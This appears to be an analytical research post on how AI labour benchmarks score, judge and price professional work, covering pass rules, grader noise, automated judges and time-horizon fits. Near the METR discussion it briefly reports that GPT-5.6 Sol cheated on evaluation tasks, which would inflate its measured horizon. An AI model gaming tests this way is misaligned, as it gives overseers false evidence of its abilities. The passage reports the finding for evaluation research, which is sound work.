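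AI systems succeeded mostly on projects involving sound, images, writing and simple code. They made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment and wrote code for interactive charts. Manus produced two acceptable Halloween adverts for Facebook, with recipe photographs and a discount code. Such projects require little use of professional design software, which the agents of 2025 handled badly.

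By July 2026 the failures had become less obvious. In one project, a tree-care company wants a 60-second animated advert and supplies only a voiceover recording, so the AI has to invent every scene and match it to the words. The newer models produced smoother animation that followed the voice more closely, but Fable 5's version still wasn't good enough to deliver. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also failed on a tree-care video in 2025, and both attempts count as zero in the automation rate.

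The rate gives no credit for work that falls just short, so it can stay flat while the work improves and then rise quickly when many projects meet the standard at about the same time. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate Elo ratings from direct comparisons between AI systems. They set the human professionals at 1,000, a human reference point that GDPval-AA now lacks. In 2025 the ratings separated Manus (509) from Gemini 2.5 Pro (411), although both failed nearly every project.

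### Better models and better working conditions

The testers also changed the setup the AI systems worked in. In the 2025 tests, the in-house scaffold for models that can operate a computer had a default time limit of one hour. Brand and Burnham say the scaffold also lacked much of the relevant software, and they think the first results probably understated what the models could do.

For the July 2026 results, each system had up to 24 hours per project. It worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D modelling and GIMP for image editing, and could use a powerful graphics processor when needed. The testers ran the Claude models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, which are Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. They added a tool that let the models take screenshots, click and type.

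They also added a second AI agent as a critic, because the agents doing the work tended to overrate it. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. It sends the work back for revision until it is satisfied or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety says that this improves results but gives no figure. A gain is plausible, since GPT-5's win rate on GDPval rose five points when OpenAI instructed it to inspect its own files.

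A larger budget alone would probably have made little difference. In 2025 the testers allowed $30 per project, but the average run cost $2.34 and none reached the limit. The models stopped because they treated the work as finished. In the new setup, the critic prompts them to keep working and so use more of the $50 or $150 budget.

More time and better software don't seem to explain the rise by themselves either. According to Brand and Burnham, the testers lengthened the time limit considerably and installed more programs before they ran Claude Opus 4.5. It passed nine projects, only three more than Manus.

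The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is the best evidence that the models themselves improved. Both ran in Claude Code with the same time limit and a critic. Fable 5 passed 38 projects, while Opus 4.8 passed 20. If the projects were a random sample of such work, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. The five-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be due to chance.

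Fable 5 had three times the budget, which complicates the comparison, but it also costs more per token, the unit of text developers charge for, so $150 did not buy three times as much work. The Center for AI Safety set both limits high enough for most projects to finish within them, so I think most of the difference comes from the model. Testing at several budgets would show whether that is right, and the Center plans to study the effect of cost.

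The same comparison isn't possible for the whole rise from 2.5% to 15.8%, because nobody appears to have published a score for an older model under the July conditions. The closest evidence is a 2025 test of GPT-5 in two scaffolds, where it passed four projects using a command line and two using a graphical desktop. The scaffold can evidently affect the score, but the counts are too small to show how much. Rerunning GPT-5 or Opus 4.6 with 24 hours and a critic would show how many of the 32 additional passes came from the new setup.

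The size of the increase is also uncertain because it is measured from a starting point of only six projects. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar freelance work, a rough 95% interval for the increase would be about threefold to fifteenfold. Scale Labs does not publish an interval for the automation rate.

The best system tested in 2025 could do about one in forty of these projects to an acceptable standard, and the best in July 2026 could do nearly one in six. The cause of this rise hardly matters to a company deciding whether to hire a freelancer, but it matters much more to a forecaster. Another sixfold rise would take the automation rate to about 95%, but the testers can't benefit again from moving from one hour to 24 or from adding a first critic.

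## Who judges the work and how strict the pass rule is

GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, the test that Patwardhan and colleagues built, but passed only 6.25% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI). GPT-5.2, an earlier model, won or tied 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, but its best automation rate on the Scale Labs RLI leaderboard was 2.5%.

The type of work explains part of the difference, since the RLI leans towards multimedia and GDPval towards research and writing. But models can also do badly on office documents when the pass rule is strict. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 130 healthcare and finance tasks from the data company Surge AI. The tasks call for documents such as appeal letters, credit memos and chart notes, and an attempt passes only if it meets every item in an expert's rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro won or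 tied 67.3% of comparisons on GDPval but passed none of its DAYJOB attempts.

DAYJOB's tasks also take longer than GDPval's and come with shorter requests and far more files to search, so the pass rule can't explain all of that difference either.

The two main tests also hold the AI's work to different standards. A GDPval grader decides which of two files is better, without having to judge whether either is good enough to use. A flawed spreadsheet can therefore win if the other is worse, and a usable one can still lose to an excellent one. RLI evaluators also look at the human version, but they fail any work that a reasonable client would refuse.

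The pass rule affects what a human would score. On GDPval, a second, equally good professional would win about half the time. On the RLI, the original freelancers would score 100%, because their own files set the standard. Another competent freelancer would presumably score less, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. If GDPval's graders also said whether they would send each file to a client, their answers would show how much of the gap between the two benchmarks' scores comes from the difference in pass rules.

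### What disagreement does to a score

GDPval's graders are experts, but they often disagree. To measure this, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's file, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 71%, while graders who tossed coins would agree about 50% of the time.

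A simple model shows what this does to the results. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and each grader independently finds it with probability q. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

which gives q ≈ 0.82. If the model's file is really the better one in a share T of comparisons, its expected score is

0.82T + 0.18(1 − T) = 0.18 + 0.64T

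A model with a true score of 40% would score about 44%, and one with a true score of 60% would score about 56%. The noise moves every score other than 50% towards 50%, so models look closer to parity with experts than they are. It also shrinks a 20-point gap between two models to 13 points. Averaging the verdicts of more graders makes the score steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

Under the same model, no system could score above 82%, but GPT-5.5 did. Either graders agreed more often about its work, or ties, which count in full, raised its score. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest AI models, whose files were easiest to tell from a professional's. Agreement was therefore probably below 71% for models close to parity, and the pull towards 50% was probably stronger than in this example.

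The RLI takes a majority vote of three evaluators, which lowers the pass rate for work that each evaluator would probably reject. If each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of accepting an animation, it passes about 10% of the time. Averaging the three verdicts would give it an expected score of 20%.

### Automated judges and polished failures

Expert grading is slow, so OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. On the assumptions above, it would be right in about 74% of comparisons, against 82% for a human expert. It agreed with the experts least often when grading the work of strong OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models rate their own output more highly. It also handled sounds other than speech poorly, had no internet access and could run only Python, so the researchers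 excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks.

On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety tried a more capable judge, an AI agent that opened both the AI's files and the freelancer's in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. Human evaluators had passed four older systems on 3.3% of projects overall, so the testers calibrated the judge by adjusting a single threshold until it passed about the same share for those systems. They then ran it on two newer models that had not been used in the calibration.

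| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older systems, used for calibration | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, while human evaluators passed 15. At least 28 of the judge's passes were therefore wrong by the human standard. From the older systems to Opus 4.8, the judge's scores rose nearly sixfold, while the human scores rose about two and a half times.

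The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. That is encouraging for tests such as GDPval-AA, where AI judges only have to rank models. But the Center names only six systems, and placing the two new models above the four old ones was the easiest part of ranking them. The judge found a two-project gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, compared with five for the human evaluators.

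According to the Center for AI Safety, judging these files takes the same skills as making them. To catch GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture in the apartment project, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software, move around it and see that the geometry is wrong. An agent that can't do this reliably while building a bathroom will also be unreliable as a judge.

This would also explain why the calibration failed. Many of the older failures were easy for a judge to reject. Once models deliver complete and attractive files, the remaining faults are the hardest for the judge to find. An automated judge calibrated on weak models is therefore likely to overrate stronger ones, and its scores may rise fastest when scores from human judges are rising too.

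### Most of the criteria or all of them

A rubric makes judging easier by replacing one broad question with many narrow ones, but someone still has to decide how many criteria a deliverable must meet. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest. Its average score is 95%, but its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model improves to 99% on each criterion, its average score rises by four points, while its chance of meeting all 20 rises to about 82%.

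In real work the failures are not independent, and DAYJOB shows how much this matters. Its healthcare rubrics have a median of 47.5 criteria and its finance rubrics 57.5. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest strict score in both fields. Finley and colleagues also report how often it would pass under looser rules, so readers can work out how far its attempts fell short.

| Result of Opus 5.5's attempt | Healthcare | Finance |
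|---|---|---|
| Met every criterion | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| Missed exactly one | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| Missed more than one but met at least 90% | 24.6% | 25.4% |
| Met fewer than 90% | 37.6% | 41.7% |

If misses in healthcare had been independent, a full-pass rate of 24.7% would imply that about 59% of attempts missed at most one criterion. The actual figure was 37.8%. Misses cluster in the same attempts, so many attempts miss several criteria instead of just one. The strict rule counts some nearly finished work as failures, but less than the calculation with 20 criteria suggests.

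An attempt can also pass while missing the most important criterion. In a DAYJOB task, an investment fund's administrator asks whether anything should stop its first reports from going to the client. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. Finley and colleagues point out that a model could find the error and still recommend releasing the reports as soon as someone confirms how the price was quoted, before anyone corrects it. Such an attempt can meet 19 of the rubric's 20 criteria and pass at a 95% threshold despite giving the administrator the wrong answer.

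GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on this task. It found two smaller pricing errors totaling $132,000 and recommended holding the reports, but it didn't question the price in cents and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay. A partial score would give credit for the two correct findings, but a client who relied on the memo would still have received a fund valuation $25.7 million too high.

Strict pass rules magnify the judge's errors. DAYJOB's judge is another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. If it wrongly rejected just 1% of the criteria an attempt had met, a perfect answer to a 50-criterion task would pass only 61% of the time. If it wrongly accepted criteria an attempt had missed, some flawed answers would pass. Opus 5.5's 13-point lead over GPT-6 Astra in healthcare also deserves some caution, because Opus 5.5 and the judge come from the same company and models tend to favour output like their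 own.

### Scripts as judges

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) avoids AI judges where it can. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, which the researchers turned into 1,490 tasks across 55 fields of computer-based work. Scripts compare the agent's files with hidden reference answers. Most tasks have a gate, a basic condition the work must meet before it earns any credit for quality. For example, a program that controls a cutting machine must not crash the tool into anything. Where only an AI model can judge, as with a video clip, the model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers.

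The best full-pass rate in the paper was 24.0%, for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software. On the 67 easiest tasks, it passed 38.1%, but its average score, which includes partial credit, was 64.7%. On the 38 hardest, it passed none and averaged 11.2%. Readers who saw only the partial scores could overestimate how much of the easier work the system can complete.

Later models have done better on a revised set of 122 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first in November 2026, with a full-pass rate of 45.9% and an average score of 77.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4%, or three fewer tasks. The two measures can rank models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 tasks and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash passed 36, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the lower average score, 48.4% compared with 58.9%.

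Without a human judge, the test can include only work that a script can check. Sun and colleagues would reject a request to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no script can judge whether the game is good. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a script can play both versions and compare what happens. Their scores are easier to check than the RLI's and depend less on taste, but they are weaker evidence about work where the client doesn't already know what the answer should look like.

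### Projects delivered in stages

A professional project usually consists of several files that must be consistent with one another. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recreates 11 real projects, including a financial investigation, an audit and an apartment design, as sequences of 150 subtasks. New documents and client comments arrive during the work, and the agent has to build on its earlier files, including any mistakes in them. Scoring uses rubrics, first for each subtask and then for the final package. Certain serious faults reduce a project's final score to zero.

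Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 79.8 out of 100 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the final packages. Only half of its subtasks scored 90 or more. All seven systems scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final packages than on the subtasks. In one project, the client corrected a planned payment from 48.415 million yuan to 42.492 million. The agent recorded the new figure in its change note but left the old one in the schedule used for the rest of the calculations.

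The final packages face extra criteria, such as consistency between files, that may be harder to meet, so the drop doesn't prove that errors accumulate over a project. Agents also sometimes repaired earlier work. In a forensic accounting project, Claude failed to submit a workbook and scored zero on that subtask. During the next subtask, it found the workbook missing, rebuilt it with 3,327 rows of transactions, and earned the highest final score of any system on that project.

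DeliverBench also uses an AI judge, which agreed with experts on 93.3% of 478 decisions. That is much higher than GDPval's 66%, probably because it is easier to check whether a schedule contains the corrected payment than to say which of two reports is better. But Liu and colleagues tested this on only three projects and one system's files, so the result doesn't show whether the judge would overrate a stronger model, as the RLI judge did.

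Epoch AI's tests on its own office work also give partial credit. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That average could mean a model did about two-thirds of the tasks perfectly and failed the rest entirely, or it did about two-thirds of every task and finished none.

### Code that works and code that people accept

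Time horizons depend on automatic scoring, so it matters whether people would accept the work that passes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions from the viewpoint of a project's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, and judged that none could be accepted as it stood.

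Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. One also failed at the core task, which the tests hadn't caught. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work had taken. Four cases are so few that maintainers could still accept up to half of the code that passes.

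A larger study by METR (2026) suggests a rate near the top of that range. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged the changes than when the tests did.

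The study's reviewers favored the models by ignoring missing tests, but the models couldn't revise their code after criticism as human developers do. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests written for one particular change may reject other valid solutions, although METR found this in only one of the 27 problems it checked.

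Acceptance by a maintainer doesn't guarantee that code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes meant to make software faster. Maintainers accepted 41% of those written by AI agents and 80% of those written by people. When the researchers measured 30 accepted changes, 18 delivered the improvement and 9 either made no significant difference or made the software slower. These nine matter more than missing documentation when judging whether an AI could carry out a plan, because a plan can succeed with untidy code but not with code that fails.

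The more passing work a stricter judge rejects, the more it would shorten a time horizon. Suppose reviewers accepted 68% of the code that passed METR's tests, whatever the length of the task. A model would then have to pass the tests 74% of the time to produce acceptable work half the time. With the curve that fits GPT-5, a two-hour horizon would fall to about 34 minutes. If reviewers accepted only half of the passing code, the model would have no 50% horizon, because even a model that always passed the tests would satisfy the reviewers only half the time.

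Such a change might affect the growth trend less than the horizons themselves, since a constant acceptance rate above 50% would shorten every horizon by about the same factor. In METR's study, scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when maintainers were the judges, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR kept only the models that were the best of their time.

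Automatic scoring also needs someone to decide which passes are genuine. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The technology news site eWeek reported in July 2026 that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The longer figure is beyond the range METR considers reliable, but the difference, a factor of about 24, is larger than for any other scoring choice described here.

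## How scores are turned into money

Once a test has a rule for what counts as good work, its designers can price each task and report results in dollars, though the dollars mean something different in each test.

Patwardhan and colleagues value each GDPval task by multiplying its estimated hours by the median hourly wage in that occupation. This makes the median public task worth $175 and the most valuable one $4,114. These are estimates rather than amounts anyone paid for the files. The researchers note that the true cost would probably be higher, because the people who wrote the tasks were more experienced than a typical worker.

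The Remote Labor Index uses prices that freelancers reported. Mazeika and colleagues asked them what they had earned for a project, or what a fair price would be for remaking it from scratch. They obtained prices for 95% of the projects, totaling $143,991.

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI test from early 2025, had the closest link to real payments. It used freelance software jobs, and a model that completed a job was credited with the amount the client had paid for it. In the paper's subtitle, Miserendino and colleagues asked whether AI models could earn $1 million this way.

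### When a model saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time a professional would save by using a model. The average public task takes a professional 404 minutes (H) and GPT-5 about 4.5 minutes (M), so GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast. But a professional would save that much time only by submitting GPT-5's work without reading it.

A more realistic estimate assumes that the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task themselves if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

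E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here R is the review time, which averaged 109 minutes for GDPval's graders, and w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. The researchers use the model's win rate for w, which was 0.39 for GPT-5. The expected time is therefore

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 minutes, a speed-up of 1.12 times instead of 90. The average cost falls from $361 to about $307.

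Using the model saves time only if E[T] is less than H, which means that wH must be greater than M + R. The break-even win rate is

(M + R)/H = 113.5/404 ≈ 28%

GPT-4o won only 12.5% of comparisons, so trying it first would have made the professional slower. OpenAI's o4-mini won 29.1% and would have saved about 2% of the time. Even if a model always won, the professional would still spend 109 minutes checking each file, which would limit the speed-up to 3.6 times.

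These results are sensitive to the estimate of human time. Elsewhere, the paper puts the average for the same 220 tasks at 9.5 hours instead of 6.7. With the longer time, the break-even rate falls to 20% and GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.24.

The researchers also consider a professional who keeps asking the model to try again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, w, the professional needs 1/w attempts on average, and GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39. It could be higher, because people would improve their instructions and get quicker at reviewing. But GPT-5's 39% win rate is an average over all tasks. If it won 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, its average would be the same, and a professional who kept retrying on the second half would never finish. GPT-5 did fail some of METR's tasks on every attempt.

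In other ways the formula understates the speed-up. It assumes that the professional starts again after rejecting a file, when they could often repair it. It also treats every file that fails to beat the human's as useless. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review GPT-5 files that had lost to the human version. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings the experts preferred GPT-5's version. Only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the professional redid only the files in those two groups, about 18% of GPT-5's total, the speed-up would be about 2.2 times.

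### What a catastrophic mistake costs

The formula leaves out any damage the work does, as the researchers acknowledge. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing files were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used the work. Examples include insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of comparisons, about 1.8% of all its files were catastrophic, or slightly less if some of the 61% were ties.

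Using GPT-5's work without review saves about $360 a task, or nearly $20,000 over 55 tasks, so one catastrophic error costing $20,000 would cancel the saving. This is only an illustration, and it ignores the cost of ordinary failures. The cost of a catastrophic error could range from almost nothing for an insulted customer to far more than $20,000 for a wrong diagnosis.

Review would catch many of these errors, but it reduces the saving to about $54 a task. If reviewers missed one catastrophic error in ten, an average cost of about $30,000 per missed error would cancel the saving.

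A task's wage value does not measure how much an error could cost. In the DAYJOB task about an investment fund, the valuation error was $25.7 million, an amount that did not depend on the hourly wage of the person checking the reports.

### Dollars earned and autoflation

For the RLI, "dollars earned" is the total price of the projects that an AI system completes to an acceptable standard. Mazeika and colleagues also define "autoflation", the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls if clients use the cheapest acceptable option for each one:

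autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human prices)

Suppose freelancers charge $200, $600 and $1,000 for three projects, and an AI system completes only the first, for $50. The total cost falls from $1,800 to $1,650. Scale Labs also defines "cost savings" as the average of the percentages saved on each project, which gives a cheap project as much weight as an expensive one.

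| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 1 of 3 projects | 33% |
| Dollars earned | price of the first project | $200 |
| Autoflation | $150 saved out of $1,800 | 8.3% |
| Cost savings | average of 75%, 0% and 0% | 25% |

In the 2025 tests, Manus earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total, although it completed 2.5% of the projects. Ranking systems by dollars also changes their order. Grok 4 completed five projects and earned $858, while GPT-5 completed four and earned $1,180.

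A few expensive projects have a large effect on these figures. The most expensive one, at $22,500, accounts for 16% of the total value. That is probably more than twice as much as the cheapest half of the projects combined. A system that completed only that project would have an automation rate of 0.4% but earn 13 times as much as Manus.

Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, a news article about the first results, put autoflation at 4% by October 2025. The earnings of the six systems add up to almost exactly 4% of the total, so that figure would mean the systems completed almost none of the same projects. Since they tended to succeed at similar kinds of work, the true figure was probably lower, unless the calculation included other systems.

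The Center for AI Safety gave no dollar figures with its July 2026 results, and the top automation rate has since risen well above Fable 5's 15.8%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports scores that Anthropic published on 9 November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. If those were the 99 cheapest, they would be worth at most 14% of the total value. The real share is probably much higher, since AI systems do no worse on the RLI's longer projects, which tend to cost more.

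Autoflation also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. When the AI fails, the formula counts only the freelancer's price, so it measures the saving for a client who already knows which jobs the AI can do. The omission made little difference in 2025, when attempts were cheap. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project in July 2026, clients would have paid about $950 in AI costs for each acceptable result, compared with an average freelance price of $633. Fable 5 actually spent less, but clients would also have had to check every result.

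Neither measure can fall below zero. An AI system that completes a $200 project and causes $20,000 of damage on the next one is still credited with $200. In a simulated business scored by profit, an agent can lose money.

### What a price depends on

The price of a job depends on who else could do it. Dividing average value by average time gives $42 to $54 for an hour of GDPval work, depending on which of the paper's two time estimates you use, and about $22 for an hour of RLI work. GDPval uses American wages, while Upwork's freelancers compete with people around the world. The RLI's projects are harder for AI systems, even though they pay less per hour.

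The same file can have two very different prices. Mazeika and colleagues paid an average of $41 for a sample of finished work, about a fifteenth of the average project price. The freelancers had already done the work, and the researchers didn't need it for its original purpose, such as a new logo or a bathroom redesign.

AI is changing what clients pay for. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand in the kinds of work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. A freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got the job, while education, job history and client ratings became worse ones.

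Prices can also fall while demand grows. A Chinese news report, Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), gives Upwork's figures for contracts in generative AI and creative production. In the first quarter of 2026, there were 90% more contracts than a year earlier, but average income per contract was 13% lower, so total income rose by about 65%. Huxiu attributes the lower pay to more freelancers learning to use the same tools, though the contracts may also have been for smaller jobs.

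A job's price also depends on the client's budget. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. A client with more money can order a larger job, but the work isn't necessarily harder per hour.

The RLI keeps the prices from when the freelancers did the work. If it used current prices, AI systems that made a type of work cheaper would reduce their own earnings on it. Mazeika and colleagues think the original prices probably understate today's value because they aren't adjusted for inflation, but these prices could just as well overstate the value of work that AI has made cheaper.

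RLI projects that take more hours tend to have higher prices. The correlation between price and hours is 0.785 when both are on logarithmic scales, so differences in hours account for about 62% of the variation in price. But AI systems' success on these projects doesn't fall as the hours rise, so price is little help in predicting which ones they will fail. Price would be a better guide to difficulty if clients kept raising their offers until somebody solved the problem.

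A project's price also doesn't show how much a worker can do without help. The price a client paid for an apartment design may have covered messages, revisions and changes of mind. The RLI leaves these out by giving the AI a complete brief, but the AI is still credited with the full price if it completes this simplified version.

Price is an even worse guide to a task's consequences. A harmful plan could depend on a five-minute phone call that persuades a bank not to freeze an account, but five minutes of a call-centre worker's time costs very little.

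Money is a useful measure because it provides a common unit for trades as different as animation and accounting, and because a real payment is evidence that somebody wanted the work. A simple count treats a $50 job and a $22,500 one as equal, which doesn't help a company estimate its costs. Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval and the RLI to go along with practical usefulness. That is a good reason to use dollars when estimating AI's effect on spending, though GDPval's wage values and some of the RLI's prices are estimates rather than actual payments.

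### Choosing tasks that workers want to hand over

Economic value also influences which tasks a benchmark contains. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to this in *JobBench*. They argue that tests such as GDPval and the RLI treat professionals as labour for AI to replace, and they would rather test AI on the duties that workers want to hand over.

JobBench starts from Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each duty in their occupation. Reporters, for example, particularly want help checking facts against reference materials. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit an article from sources that someone has already gathered. In JobBench's version, the AI has to compare water-quality records from several years with official guidance, find where pollution exceeded the limits and identify the communities most at risk.

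JobBench still relies partly on economic value. Li and colleagues kept occupations whose average rating was above 3 out of 5, then ranked them by total wages to choose the final 35. The benchmark could therefore leave out duties that workers in low-wage occupations would happily give up.

The resulting 130 tasks are split into a main set and an easy set. Each task's rubric groups its criteria into chains, and the AI gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9% on the main set. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, compared with a win-or-tie rate of 83.0% on GDPval.

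Some of that gap comes from the different scoring rules, and some from how Li and colleagues built the tasks. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easy set, which covers the same occupations but has fewer conflicts between sources and needs no web search. JobBench's difficulty therefore doesn't seem to come from asking workers what they want to delegate. The main set is better evidence of open-world competence than GDPval because the AI has to find information and decide which source to trust. A test could require this regardless of how its designers chose the occupations.

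Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also reject shares of GDP as a basis for choosing tasks, but for a different reason: they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few fields, and they think the strongest models already cost more than they are worth for many ordinary tasks. Their 206 tasks leave out government and real estate and include chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading. For someone worried about a hostile plan, cybersecurity and biology are more relevant than most of GDPval's 44 occupations, though they account for a small share of the country's wages.

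## Does longer work mean more failure?

A time horizon makes sense only if models fail more often as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian's definition requires the success rate to fall with every increase in the time a task takes humans. Otherwise, there may be no single task length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

METR's software tasks meet the condition overall. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope that corresponds to a β of about 0.87 in the formula p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). That β is close to the 0.8 calculated earlier for GPT-5, and it means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

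There is less evidence for the longest tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's enlarged suite, and only five have measured lengths. Experts estimated the lengths of most of the others. An expert may well guess a longer time for a task that looks hard, which would make length seem a better predictor of failure than it is.

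Models also did steadily worse as tasks got longer in GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025), winning most often on tasks of up to two hours.

The two tests built on freelance jobs show no such decline. On SWE-Lancer, the programming test with real payments, a job's price did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed. Price is only a rough stand-in for working time, but the result surprised METR because the jobs seemed similar to its own tasks. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the original horizon paper's main authors wrote that they still didn't know the reason.

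In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index (RLI) projects by how long freelancers had taken to complete them. Each model's pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly as project length increased. The Center decided that a time horizon would fit the data poorly and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

### What a flat curve does to the horizon

The formula can also be written in terms of the logarithm of the odds:

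ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − β ln t, where a = β ln h

The 50% horizon is therefore

h = e^(a/β)

As β approaches zero, the horizon goes to infinity if a is positive and to zero if a is negative. At β = 0, the model is equally likely to succeed on every task, so no task length separates the tasks it can do from those it can't.

The horizon becomes unstable before β reaches zero, as a large study of occupational tasks shows. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 job duties from O*NET and had GPT-5 write realistic examples of them. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered the examples in text. Workers with experience of the job rated over 60,000 answers and estimated how long each task would take a person.

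Success fell only slightly as tasks got longer. For answers that a manager would accept without edits, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.12. The horizons below are calculated from the study's fitted curves for three standards of quality.

| Standard, with no edits needed | Answers that met it | Implied 50% horizon |
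|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60.0% | about 100 hours |
| At least as good as an average worker's | 49.7% | about 2.6 hours |
| Better than an average worker's | 27.0% | about 0.2 seconds |

Raising the standard from the lowest to the middle level lowers the models' success rate by about ten percentage points but shortens their time horizon almost fortyfold. The success rate used to define the horizon matters even more. At the lowest standard, the 50% horizon is 100 hours and the 80% horizon is under three seconds.

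METR leaves out a benchmark if, for more than half the models, doubling the task length divides the odds of success by less than 1.28. In this study, doubling the length divides the odds by about 1.08, so METR would not have reported a horizon.

A flatter curve also makes progress look faster. If newer models raise the log-odds of success by δ a year, the horizon doubles every (β ln 2)/δ years, where β is the steepness of the curve, so halving β halves the doubling time. Mertens and colleagues report a doubling time of 2.7 months, which is shorter than METR's. But they estimate that success falls four times as steeply on METR's tasks as on theirs. With that slope, the same yearly improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. They prefer to measure progress by the yearly gain in success rate, which was 8 to 10 percentage points.

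If success rises with project length, β is negative and the curve predicts success rates above 50% only for projects longer than the 50% point. For example, if a model passes 10% of five-hour projects and 15% of fifty-hour projects, extending the curve gives a 50% point of about 280,000 hours, or 140 working years. It is absurd to conclude that the model would pass most projects longer than that.

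### Why some long jobs are easy

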